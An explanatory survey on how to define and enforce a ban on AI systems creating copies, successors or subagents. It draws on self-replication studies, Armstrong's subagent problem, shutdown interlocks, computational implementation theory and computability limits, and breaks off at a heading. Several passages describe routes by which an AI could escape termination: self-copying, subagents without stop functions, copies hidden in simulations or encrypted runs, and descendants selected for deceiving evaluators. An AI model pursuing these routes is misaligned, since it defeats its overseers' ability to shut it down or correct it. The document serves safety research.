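# Designing AI systems that never create copies or successors: definitions, formal models and limits

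## What a ban on creating other AIs would have to say

An AI system is a computer program, so anyone with the right files and enough hardware can start another copy. An AI system that can operate a computer may be able to copy itself without a person's help, and it may also be able to write a new and different AI to carry on its work. Some researchers want systems that never do either. In a statement from a meeting in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio and other AI scientists asked that no AI system be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covered building new AIs of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a study from Fudan University that quotes the statement, reports that some systems can already copy themselves without human help.

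An avoidance constraint is a rule in an AI's design that the AI must never create another agent. The design has to define what the AI must not create, precisely enough for a machine to follow, and then give the AI an incentive to comply or remove its ability to do otherwise. Nobody appears to have published a design that does all of this, with a formal definition of creating an agent and a proof that the AI never does it. Existing work supplies parts of such a design, though most of it was developed for other purposes.

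### Agents, programs and instances

An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defined agents similarly and added that his argument holds whatever the agent's goal or internal machinery, so neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all face the same pressures. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to its next action. Its utility function gives each possible outcome a score, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For a chess-playing robot, the score might be the number of games it wins. Because outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares actions by expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

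A program is a set of instructions. It can be stored in a file, but the file does nothing by itself. A physical process instantiates a program by running it, and each particular running, at one place and time, is an instance. A single file can give rise to any number of instances, and deleting the file need not stop any of them. The Fudan study counts a replica only if it is running, so by its definition an AI that only copies its own files has not replicated. A ban that used this definition would let an AI leave its files on a thousand disks, where somebody else, or a timer, might start them.

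A copy is an instance with the same program and memory as the original at the moment of copying. A successor is an agent that another agent builds to carry on the builder's goals, whether or not the builder continues to exist. A subagent is created or recruited by another agent to serve that agent's goals while that agent still exists. A descendant is any of these, or anything they create in turn.

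Self-modification, an agent's change to its own program, policy or goals, is hard to separate from creating copies or successors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, lists making tools, making successors and learning as ways for an agent to improve, but warns that sorting these into separate kinds already assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its surroundings. If an AI can edit its own code, the difference between changing itself and replacing itself may be largely a matter of how the change is labelled.

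### Why anyone would want the ban

Omohundro argued that a sufficiently powerful chess robot will resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines and copy itself unless its designers take great care. Copying serves its goal in two ways, because a robot that is off wins no games and a robot with more computers can win more of them. The argument does not depend on the goal being chess. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) made the stronger claim that creating a powerful subagent with the same goal is "in a sense, the ultimate convergent instrumental goal". A convergent instrumental goal is a step that helps with a great many different final aims.

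That generality is somewhat overstated. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the parallel argument about self-preservation, which starts from Nick Bostrom's thesis that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once, and a means that helps with one may not help with the whole set. An agent that also gives weight to human preferences may have reason not to use it. The argument needs further premises about what the goals are and how the agent balances them.

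The objection applies to copying with little change. It weakens the claim that nearly every AI would make helpers, but this hardly helps a designer who does not know what goals an AI has ended up with. If other goals can outweigh the usefulness of a helper, though, a designer might try to give the AI such a goal.

Restrictions on an AI also tend not to apply to the subagents it creates. *The subagent problem is really hard*, an earlier note of Armstrong's, gives several examples. An AI told to achieve X within a fixed number of computer cycles can use a few of them to build a subagent that pursues X with no such limit. An AI whose goal is only a good-enough result can achieve it by building an AI that maximises. An AI that answers questions from inside a sealed system can stay inside while it plans an unsealed copy.

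Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a safety interlock that shuts an agent down once its projected power passes a threshold. The interlock measures the combined power of the agent and its subagents, so it can fire before the agent finishes building its first subagent. But if the two cross the threshold only after the subagent has started, the interlock stops the main agent and the subagent carries on. The subagent probably has no interlock of its own, because the main agent built it to raise a score and an interlock would not help with that.

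In Holtman's earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a factory agent hands petrol engine production to a subagent and has no incentive to give it a stop function. Holtman was fairly unconcerned about this gap, arguing that agents will usually prefer subagents they can redirect. The 2021 paper calls the general problem of stopping subagents in an emergency unsolved. That seems the safer judgment, because an agent that wants control over its subagents may still have no reason to let anyone else stop them.

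The same difficulty arises in diplomacy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what guarantees the United States could give other countries about the conduct of its AI systems, and notes that a guarantee about one system does not cover the next one it helps to build. The paper suggests a rule that each system would pass on to its successor, under which system n refuses to help create system n+1 unless n+1 will carry the guarantee too. An AI that builds no successors would not need such a rule. The paper lists three drawbacks of the rule: steering one generation is already hard, the rule would deliberately suppress people's ability to change the goals of later systems, and a technique for locking in good principles would lock in bad ones equally well.

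Switching off the original AI achieves little once its helpers are running. In an earlier note, Armstrong calls installing an off button trivial and accepts that designers can motivate an AI to let people press it, but that kind of motive gives the AI no reason to ensure that people can switch off its subagents too. The Fudan study quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making a similar point: "A system that can replicate itself onto other machines can escape termination".

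### Selection among descendants

If an AI system has enough descendants, a bad outcome can arise without anyone intending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues informally that if AI systems replicate and adapt, the copies that are best at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference will displace the others. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) provides a model for checking when this kind of reasoning holds.

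In the model, programs sit on an infinite tree. Each program m proposes a descendant, and Q(n, m) is the probability that the proposal is program n. These probabilities follow from the programs themselves, and humans cannot set them. What humans do set is the fitness f(m), the amount of computing resource they allocate to m's descendants. If y(m, t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

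y(n, t+1) = Σₘ Q(n, m) · f(m) · y(m, t).

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible. When one AI creates another, a single step can change the whole system, and the process never returns to an earlier point on the tree of successors.

Fitness need not rise. If each program proposes exactly one descendant, and each descendant is a little less fit than its parent, average fitness can fall to zero because there are no alternative descendants to select from. Harris gets an upward trend by adding a condition called η-locking, under which every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If the fitness of reachable programs also has a finite least upper bound M, then average fitness converges to M, and the share of the population with fitness close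 to M goes to one.

To sketch the proof, suppose M is 2 and η is 0.1, and consider the locked programs with fitness above 1.9. Some such program must appear, because programs' fitness comes arbitrarily close to 2. If its fitness is 1.95, its locked line multiplies by 1.95 every generation. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. An unlocked program with fitness above 1.9 loses a tenth of its offspring to the locked group, which leaves at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 offspring outside it. The locked group therefore takes over the population, and the same reasoning works for any threshold closer to 2.

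The process maximises fitness, regardless of what produces it. Harris considers a case in which an AI's fitness is the sum of two independently inherited contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both contributions go to their maximum. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective task performance, which would remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, although systems could still game the tasks.

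The model leaves out communication between AIs, strategic behaviour and recombination of code, and its convergence result fails if fitness has no upper limit. It also assumes that humans control the computing resources, so its advice about objective criteria does not apply to an AI that spreads to machines outside their control. The locked copies preserve whatever fitness a lineage has reached, and the proof uses only the fact that their fitness stays constant down the line. A ban on exact copies that allowed altered ones would therefore not be enough to break the mechanism, because altered successors that perform equally well would also preserve fitness.

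### A predicate, an attribution rule and a reason to comply

An avoidance constraint needs a predicate that determines whether a given thing is a descendant, an attribution rule that determines whether the AI caused it to exist, and a motive or mechanism that makes the AI comply. A proposal can handle one of these well without addressing the others.

Existing definitions vary in breadth. The Fudan study looks for a running, separate copy with the same functionality. The Beijing statement covers any new AI of similar or greater ability, which excludes a weaker helper. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define "subagent" well, and thinks a flawed definition is worse than it looks because it encourages building something just outside it.

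A ban would also have to say when a new copy counts as created by the AI, a question that gets less attention. An engineer might start a second server because the AI recommended it, or a data centre's software might launch more instances when traffic rises. The Fudan definition counts only replication without human assistance, so it excludes cases where an AI persuades a person to type the last command.

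Doubrovinski (2026) studies a simple version of this question in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together by a fixed local rule. Under one such rule, each cell becomes the sum of its four neighbours modulo 2, and any starting pattern later appears as many exact copies. The pattern does nothing to cause this, because the rule copies every pattern. John von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, by contrast, reads a description of itself, builds a new machine from it and copies the description into the new machine.

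Doubrovinski uses an intervention to distinguish an object built from its description from one that was merely copied. He removes the object's machinery, leaves its description in place, and checks whether the description still multiplies. He also proves, in an abstract model of reproduction, that no criterion computed from the observed run alone can make this distinction. These results are about idealised grids, and an AI in a data centre does not divide as neatly into machinery and description. Still, they suggest that a complete log of events might not settle whether an AI caused a descendant, and that an attribution rule will have to refer to what would have happened if the AI had been different or had acted differently.

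Omohundro was most pessimistic about compliance. He expected that a system given a revulsion to changing its own code would build proxy agents to do the modified computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of the code and change that layer. Alex Mennen, commenting on Armstrong's 2016 note, suspected that stopping a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls it has no incentive to evade by creating them. Armstrong agreed, but thought that trying to prevent subagents directly was still worth some effort.

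Some ordinary software has all three parts. Cloudflare, a cloud computing company, offers developers a framework in which agents routinely create subagents. The framework keeps a registry of each agent's children, and deleting a child also deletes the child's own subagents. A descendant is whatever a particular function call creates, the parent is the agent that made the call, and a developer who wants no descendants can withhold the function. This works because every child is created through that function. The registry would not record a child that an agent created on a server rented from another company. A ban with a wide predicate would also outlaw this framework, which people use for such things as managing separate chats.

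### Four places to intervene

Armstrong sorts the possible approaches by what they try to control about subagents: their existence, their creation, their influence or their independence.

| Target | Armstrong's suggested method | What the AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Require that the AI's actions be non-disruptive or undetectable | Make subagents that leave no detectable trace |
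| Creation | Restrict the AI to a specific set of outputs | Anything the permitted outputs allow, including through the people who read them |
| Influence | Detect important effects and prevent them | Make subagents that matter little |
| Independence | Keep subagents aligned with the original, so that they end when it does | Make as many as it likes |

Only control over existence or creation would give a strict ban. The other two kinds of control accept that descendants may appear and try to make them harmless. These categories are not perfectly distinct. In the earlier note, Armstrong says that methods for reducing an AI's impact generally do not prevent subagents and only limit their influence. The exception he finds promising is an AI motivated to erase all traces of itself, presumably including its subagents.

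Restricting an AI's outputs to a permitted list avoids the need to define a descendant, provided that nothing on the list can produce one. Armstrong expects influence and independence to be particularly tricky. A formal measure of importance has to match the informal idea, and making subagents end when the original does requires a well-defined goal of dying, which he says is lacking.

The existing formal guarantees nonetheless concern independence. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) requires any subagents or successors an agent builds to respect shutdown commands. For agents that create others, it proves a bound on the probability of violating any of its safety criteria, provided the agent's learning and planning errors are limited. An agent that meets the requirement can still create descendants.

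## When does a physical system run a given program?

A program is a mathematical object, but a rule against creating descendants has to apply to physical events, such as voltages changing in a chip. The rule therefore needs a definition of when a physical system runs a program. If the definition is too narrow, an AI can start a copy that does not count as one, while a definition that is too wide makes the AI break the rule whatever it does. Philosophers call the question of when a physical system runs a program the problem of computational implementation, and most of them came to it through disputes about whether minds are programs.

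Five cases help to compare the candidates. In each, the program is the AI's own.

1. The AI's weights, the numbers that fix a neural network's behaviour, sit in a file on a disk and nobody loads them.
2. A computer runs the program on encrypted data, so its memory looks like noise to anyone without the key.
3. A computer runs the program at one step per year.
4. The program runs on a simulated computer, which is part of some other program.
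5. Water runs through a pile of rocks, and somebody offers a table that matches the water's successive states to the program's.

Most people would say that the program runs in the second, third and fourth cases but not in the other two. A definition that gives a different answer for any of them needs a good justification.

### Matching physical states to program states

The simplest definition requires only that someone can pair the physical system's states with the program's states. The pairing must be such that whenever the program goes from state X to state Y, a system in a physical state paired with X goes into one paired with Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this "simple mapping account" to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s.

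The encyclopedia's example is a rock warming in the morning sun, which passes through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. Suppose a device alternates between two states, 0 and 1. If we pair T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, the rock has gone through 0101, and by the simple mapping account it has run the device's program.

Putnam later turned this kind of matching into a general proof, which *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out and criticises. The proof concerns inputless finite automata. Such a machine has a finite list of states, a rule that fixes which state follows each one, and no outside input. The proof has five steps.

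1. Take any ordinary open system, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07. Its complete physical state never repeats exactly, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it.
2. Divide the period into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the collection of all the complete states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second, and so on. Since no state repeats, the collections do not overlap.
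3. Choose an automaton, for instance one that alternates between A and B and so must go through ABABABA.
4. Define a physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and a physical state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
5. Pair a with A and b with B. The rock goes through abababa, as the automaton requires.

The same method works for any other inputless automaton, by working out its sequence of states and grouping the rock's minutes to match. If the simple mapping account is right, every ordinary open system runs every inputless automaton. John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). In Chalmers's account of it, Searle's wall runs the word processor WordStar under a suitable interpretation.

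This would make an avoidance constraint useless, because a ban on instances would forbid either everything or nothing. An AI's program together with a fixed series of inputs is an inputless automaton, so every rock would already be running it, whatever the AI did.

Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is not a real physical state, because there seems to be no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. Ordinary computers would also be a problem for this objection, since "this memory cell holds a 1" covers an enormous number of different arrangements of electrons.

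### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers thinks the fault lies in how the word "whenever" is read. The system must be such that if it were in a, however it got there, it would go into b, and not just one in which b did follow a. Putnam's rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, the transition is not reliable, because with slightly different weather the rock might have gone from a to a different state. (Putnam does argue that a determines b, but he takes the outside conditions during the following minute as given.) Second, the automaton may have rules that were never used during the run, such as "C leads to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. The rock matches only a trace, which is the list of states from a single run, while a program also specifies what would happen in states the run never reached.

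These two requirements are easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a fixed sequence of states, and a dial, which stays in whatever position it has. Let [i, j] stand for clock state i with dial position j. We can pair [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on with the automaton's actual run. If that run leaves out some state, we can pair the missing state with [1,2], and pair [2,2], [3,2] and so on with the states that follow it. Repeating this with new dial positions eventually covers every state. Every rule of the automaton then holds reliably, including the rules its actual run never uses. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and natural clocks are common, so Putnam's result still holds with little change.

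Chalmers concludes that inputless automata are too simple to be worth worrying about, because each one follows a fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat. If the next state also depends on an input, the clock can no longer implement the automaton, because it advances the same way whatever the input is.

But there is a way round this too. A system that records every input ends up in a different state for each possible series of inputs, and one can pair each of those states with the state the automaton would have reached. Chalmers compares two machines that always output zero. One does nothing else, while the other first does a long calculation to check whether the input is a prime number. Adding an input recorder and a dial to the first machine makes it count as running the second one's program.

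This trick works only if the system already gives the right outputs. That matters a good deal to a philosopher who thinks minds depend on inner workings, but it should matter less to someone who wants to ban descendants, because a box that responds to every input exactly as the AI would is just as capable of acting.

Chalmers's own solution is the combinatorial state automaton, in which a state is a list of components [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ] and the next value of each component depends on the current values of the components and on the input. A physical system runs such an automaton if it divides into separate regions, one for each component, and each region's physical states map onto that component's values. For every transition in the specification, including those the system never goes through, the matching physical states and inputs must cause the matching next states and outputs. Turing machines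 translate directly into this form, and programs in languages such as C can be translated with more work.

The recording trick now fails. If each region records only its own past values and the inputs, the first region contains no record of the second component, but the program may require the first component's next value to depend on the second. Every region would therefore have to record the contents of all the others. No physical system could sustain this for long, because with three components the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length.

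Chalmers leaves two problems open. His definition still admits these impossibly large recorders. He thinks a better definition should exclude them, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition. His definition may also exclude the many computers that use virtual memory, which moves a value from place to place as space becomes free, so the value has no region of its own. Chalmers cannot just drop the requirement of separate regions, because without it the combinatorial automaton is no harder to run than an ordinary one. He suggests that a computer with virtual memory might run a more complicated program in the strict sense, and that this program is related to the original in a purely mathematical way.

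The second problem is the serious one for a ban, because most computers use virtual memory, whereas an AI is not going to fill the universe with recorders. The mathematical relation would have to cover every way an AI might rearrange a program's data, and Chalmers does not say what the relation is.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim: over a finite time, every open system runs the trace of an automaton executing a program. Philosophers still dispute whether a trace could be enough for a mind, but the answer does not affect a ban on descendants, because a rock that happens to match one run of an AI cannot respond to anything. A descendant is dangerous because of what it would do if circumstances were different, and Chalmers's conditionals describe this.

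Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini treat the rock differently in their 2024 robust mapping account. They require a physical state to carry the same amount of information about the course of the computation as the program state it stands for (Kersten 2026, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*). The warming rock carries too much, because its temperature shows whether the device is at its first 0 or its second, which the 0 alone does not. A clock fails for the same reason, since its reading shows the number of the step. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini use this condition to reject an automaton construction inspired by Chalmers's.

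### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, wanted a theory of an agent that models the whole universe, including the machine it runs on, and has to find itself in that model by working out where the universe runs the agent's source code. Vanessa Kosoy explained informally in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different.

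The theory uses two sets, Γ and Φ. Each element of Γ assigns an output to every program under consideration. Only one of these assignments is mathematically correct, but an agent with limited computing power does not know which. Each element of Φ is a possible history of the physical world. A hypothesis, Θ, is a joint belief about which assignment is correct and which history is actual, so it can include the belief that a certain number will appear on a screen if a certain program outputs it.

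The agent's belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one. The distributions may add up to less than one, in which case the theory calls them contributions. The definition depends on this "infra-Bayesian" form of belief. Kosoy points out in the comments on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that under an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, more or less every program would count as running all the time. An agent can consider what would follow from each possible output of a program only if it is truly undecided about that output.

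The bridge transform takes a hypothesis and determines which programs are running. In a toy example, there is a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of one lamp. The lamp is wired to come on if the output is 1 and stay off if it is 0. The hypothesis allows the pairs (1, on) and (0, off) but does not specify which is the case.

The transform adds a third item, α, the set of outputs that the physical facts leave open. The program is running if α is {1}, because the physical facts then determine the output, but not if α is {0, 1}, because both outputs remain possible. To test a proposed combination, one replaces its output with any other output in α and checks that the hypothesis still allows the result.

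- Take (1, {0, 1}, on), which would mean that the lamp is on but the program is not running. Replacing 1 with 0 gives a lamp that is on when the output is 0. The hypothesis excludes that, so the combination fails.
- Take (1, {1}, on). There is no other output in α to put in, so the combination passes.

So if the wires work, the program must be running. If the wire is broken and the lamp stays off regardless, (1, {0, 1}, off) also passes, and the program does not have to be running.

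The wiring can also be unreliable. Suppose the lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The total variation distance between these two distributions, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, is 0.6. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the transform allows for "not running" is one minus this distance, so the program is running with probability at least 0.6.

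In general, a contribution θ over triples (y, α, x), with y from Γ, α a subset of Γ and x from Φ, belongs to the bridge transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

- θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
- For every function s from Γ to Γ, replace y with s(y), delete whatever weight now has s(y) outside α, and ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

The lamp test is the case in which s sends 1 to 0.

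An agent is a program, G, that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. The universe contains an instance of G looking at a red room if the physical world is different when we suppose that G would respond to the room by raising its left hand than when we suppose that it would raise its right. This test is close to the predicate an avoidance constraint needs, and it doesn't refer to regions of space or to what the machine is made of.

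In the theory, however, the universe either runs G on a given history or does not, and there is no count of copies. "There's no such thing as number of copies", Kosoy told Filan. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but Kosoy sees no principled place to draw the line between that case and two servers side by side, or a single server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors.

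A ban on copies would therefore have to take another form, perhaps that the universe never runs G on two histories unless one continues the other. This rule would permit a duplicate that receives exactly the same inputs as the original, but the duplicate would break the rule as soon as it received a different input.

### Why the 2021 theory cannot express a ban

With the broken wire, (1, {0, 1}, off) passes the test, but so does (1, {1}, off), since again there is no other output to put in. The transform therefore leaves open whether the program is running. It can establish that a program is running, but Kosoy and Appel prove that it can never establish that one is not.

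Any description of the world may be too coarse. A model of a room in terms of furniture leaves out the chips inside the computer on the desk, and a model in terms of atoms might leave out something smaller. A finer description could always reveal a process that runs the program. Kosoy and Appel want greater detail to narrow the agent's uncertainty without ever contradicting what it had already concluded.

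Suppose a designer gives the agent a loss of 1 if a forbidden program runs and 0 if it does not. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it always assumes the program is running somewhere. The loss is then 1 whatever the agent does, so the penalty has no effect on its choices. Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this result and conclude that a loss function may never assign a lower loss when fewer programs run. They call this the monotonicity principle. As Kosoy told Filan, an agent cannot regard something as "a bad program which I don't want to run".

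So if the bridge transform defines what counts as a descendant, this agent cannot have a preference against creating descendants. Worse, the principle favours copying. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, an extra copy can never make things worse, and death is the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get such an agent to shut down. In the loss function they construct for it, only the best-off copy matters, so the agent can gain from any new copy that might do better than the existing ones.

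Restating the ban as a positive aim would still let the agent copy itself, because the theory does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. In the theory, an agent that wants diamonds wants the universe to run a computation that simulates physics with many diamonds in it. A designer could similarly have an agent want the universe to run a computation of a world history in which the agent has no copies. The agent could satisfy this aim by running a small simulated world without copies, and then copy itself any number of times outside the simulation.

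Kosoy and Appel call monotonicity the most objectionable feature of their theory, and they are not sure what to make of it. People do seem able to wish that something would not happen. They mention a simple workaround, keeping only those members of the transform in which as few programs run as possible, but expect it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

### A version without monotonicity

Ogren (2025) adopts roughly this solution in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The new "conservative" bridge transform starts from the old one and discards a contribution if the old transform contains another that fits at least as well and has fewer programs running. It then makes some repairs so that the result is still a valid belief. In the broken-wire case, it discards (1, {1}, off) and keeps (1, {0, 1}, off). The agent can now conclude that the program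 is not running, and a loss function can penalise a program for running. An agent with several copies can also care about all of them, not just the best-off one.

This makes a ban expressible, but it also means that learning more can produce a possibility the agent had previously ruled out, which could not happen in the 2021 theory. Ogren gives an example much like the broken lamp. There is one physical state, and an agent has no idea what a program outputs. Under the conservative transform, the program is definitely not running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the program is definitely running under the same transform.

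The conservative version can miss a program that is running, which is the dangerous kind of error for an avoidance constraint. If the agent's model of a data centre leaves out some process, the agent will conclude that the process runs nothing, and it may start a descendant while believing that it has kept the rule. The 2021 theory avoids this error only because it never rules out that a program is running. A designer who used the conservative version would need some guarantee that the agent's model was detailed enough. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining hole, so no such guarantee is available yet.

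Both versions also treat predicting a program's behaviour exactly as running it. Ogren gives the example of 7 × 9. If anything in the physical world depends on the answer, even 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid, then the universe has run that computation. Partial knowledge doesn't require running the program, since one can know that an experience would be unpleasant without computing every detail of it. An AI under a ban could therefore think in general terms about what a successor would do, but it could not work out the successor's exact behaviour.

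Suppose an AI screens a candidate program by starting some process if and only if the program would answer "no" to a certain question. Ogren proves that if one computation runs exactly when another has a particular result, the second must be at least partly running too. The AI would therefore have to run the candidate, at least on that question, to find out whether running it is allowed.

### The five cases compared

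The table applies each definition to the five cases. Most verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since neither Chalmers nor Kosoy and Appel go through such a list.

| Case | Simple mapping | Combinatorial automata | Robust mapping | Bridge transform (2021) | Conservative transform (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on a disk | Runs | Does not run | Does not run | Possibly runs | Does not run |
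| Encrypted run | Runs | Runs if each value has its own region | Depends on the scheme | Runs if the model includes enough to fix the output | Same as 2021 |
| Very slow run | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs if the output ever affects anything | Same as 2021 |
| Run inside a simulation | Runs | Runs, perhaps indirectly | Probably runs | Runs | Runs |
| Water through rocks | Runs | Does not run | Does not run | Possibly runs | Does not run |

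Weights stored on a disk do not change, so they do not go through the program's transitions. The state of the disk also does not depend on what the network would output if someone gave it a new question. The bridge transform has an advantage here because Φ contains whole histories, not just present states. If an AI leaves its weights where a timer will load them next year, next year's run is part of the history, and an agent that disliked such runs would take that run into account now.

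Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The matching between memory and program then depends on the secret key. Chalmers's definition allows this because it does not require the matching to be simple. If the scheme encrypts each value separately, the program runs under this definition. If it mixes many values in one block, the requirement of separate regions is not met, and whether the program runs depends on the mathematical relation that Chalmers left open. In the robust mapping account, the answer depends on whether the encrypted values reveal more about the progress of the run than the values they encode.

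Kosoy and Appel give an example with two hypotheses. In one, a physical bit equals the program's output, and in the other, it is always the opposite. The program is running under either hypothesis, but not necessarily under an even mixture of the two, because the bit then no longer reveals the output. Encrypting the output with a random secret key has the same effect. If the model also includes the key, the program is running again, because the key and the bit together determine the output.

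In practical homomorphic encryption schemes, the public key and the encrypted data together determine the hidden values, although computing them from these is infeasible. The bridge transform ignores how hard a computation is, so it counts such a run. An inspector without the secret key would still see only what looks like random data, so a definition can be correct about an encrypted descendant without helping anyone find it.

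**A very slow run.** None of the definitions mentions speed. In the bridge transform, a program that never finishes leaves no trace of its output, but one can treat each intermediate step as a separate program that does leave a trace. Adding a minimum speed to the definition would be a mistake, because a copy could run more slowly than that until someone moved it to faster hardware.

Chalmers accepts that a system can run one program by running another. In Searle's Chinese room, a person follows a program's rules by hand, making marks on paper. Chalmers compares the room to a computer running two independent programs, one in the person's brain and one in the marks on paper. He counts the second as a running program even though the person carries out its steps. Kosoy also counts a simulated run of a program as a run. A ban based on either view would therefore cover a copy that an AI hid inside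 several layers of simulated computers.

A table can match the states of water flowing through rocks to the states of an AI, but whoever writes the table has to compute the AI's states first. If the AI's program had different outputs, only the table would change. The water therefore fails Chalmers's conditionals, and under the conservative transform it does not count as running the AI. The 2021 transform cannot rule out the water or any other system. If the rocks were arranged into channels and valves that worked as logic gates, the water could run a program, and a ban would have to cover it.

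## Why no general test can find every self-copying program

A ban on descendants needs both a definition of running a program and a way to apply that definition in advance. The designer would want to test the AI before switching it on, and the AI would need to test each program it writes or downloads before running it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that no test of this kind gives the right answer for every program. A ban can do without such a test, but doing so has drawbacks.

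### A machine that builds itself

In the 1940s, John von Neumann found a way round the problem that a machine's complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on for ever. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes an early version in which the machine floats on a lake covered in loose parts, such as switches, girders and mechanical hands. It carries a tape that lists the parts of some machine and how they fit together. It reads the tape, picks up the parts it needs as they drift past, and assembles that machine.

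If the tape describes the machine that carries it, the machine builds a duplicate of itself without a tape. The original then copies its own tape and attaches the copy to the duplicate. It uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as marks to copy. The tape only has to describe the machine without its tape, which avoids an infinite regress.

The copying step ignores what the marks mean, so it also passes on any change to them, and the same machinery produces altered descendants as readily as exact ones. Rocha explains in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (2025) that von Neumann wanted this because he was looking for machines that could evolve. He thought self-replication alone was trivial, since crystals already do it.

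Von Neumann later worked out the details on a grid of cells with 29 possible states each. A universal constructor is a machine that can build whatever its tape describes. In *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, Pesavento makes a universal constructor self-reproducing by adding a description of the constructor and the ability to copy a tape. A general-purpose builder therefore needs little more to build itself, and a designer might hope to stop it by withholding the description.

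### Programs that print themselves

Withholding the description does not work in general, because some programs can reconstruct their own text. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of course notes, gives this example in the Python language:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template called s. In the template, %r marks a blank, \n starts a new line and %% stands for a single percent sign. The second line fills the blank with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is identical to the program's own two lines. Like von Neumann's machine, the program uses one description twice, as a pattern to follow and as text to copy.

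Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 extends this from printing to any computation. Let f be a computable function with two inputs, the text of a program and an ordinary input y. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* states the theorem, there is always a program n such that

φₙ(y) ≃ f(n, y) for every y.

Here φₙ is the function that program n computes, and ≃ means that both sides give the same result or neither gives one. So for any computable operation on a program's text, some program performs that operation on its own text.

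The Waterloo notes prove this by joining three pieces of program that run in order. The last piece, M, computes f and takes a program's text followed by the usual input.

1. A printer writes the text of the second and third pieces in front of the input.
2. The second piece reads that text, works out the text of the printer that would write it, and adds this to the front. The complete text of all three pieces now stands before the input.
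3. M runs on the complete text and the input.

The printer holds the text of the other two pieces but not its own, so once again nothing has to contain itself.

Kleene's theorem does not imply that every existing program can find out its own text. For example, it does not give an AI that cannot read the file holding its weights a way to print them. But a general test must be right about all programs, including those that do have their own text, and those programs make such a test impossible.

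### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend only on which outputs it gives for which inputs. An example is "on at least one input, this program outputs the text of the AI". Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

Suppose a procedure D decides whether any given program has the property. Let A be a program that has the property and B one that lacks it. By Kleene's theorem, there is a third program, C, that obtains its own text and runs D on it. C then behaves like B if D returns "yes" and like A if D returns "no", so D is wrong about C in both cases.

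LessWrong's *Rice's Theorem* describes two limits of the result. The theorem covers only the function a program computes, so a test can still establish facts about how the program runs, such as whether it stops within five steps. Also, for some properties, a machine can eventually identify any program that has the property, though it may search forever when a program lacks it. For example, a machine could try a program on more and more inputs in parallel, and if any input makes the program output the AI's text, the search will eventually find it. If there is no such input, the search may never end, so this method cannot in general confirm that a program keeps the rule against copying.

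Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, but self-copying also depends on the program's text. Two programs with different texts can give the same output, and that output is a copy of at most one of them. A separate proof is therefore needed to show that no general test can find every self-copying program.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

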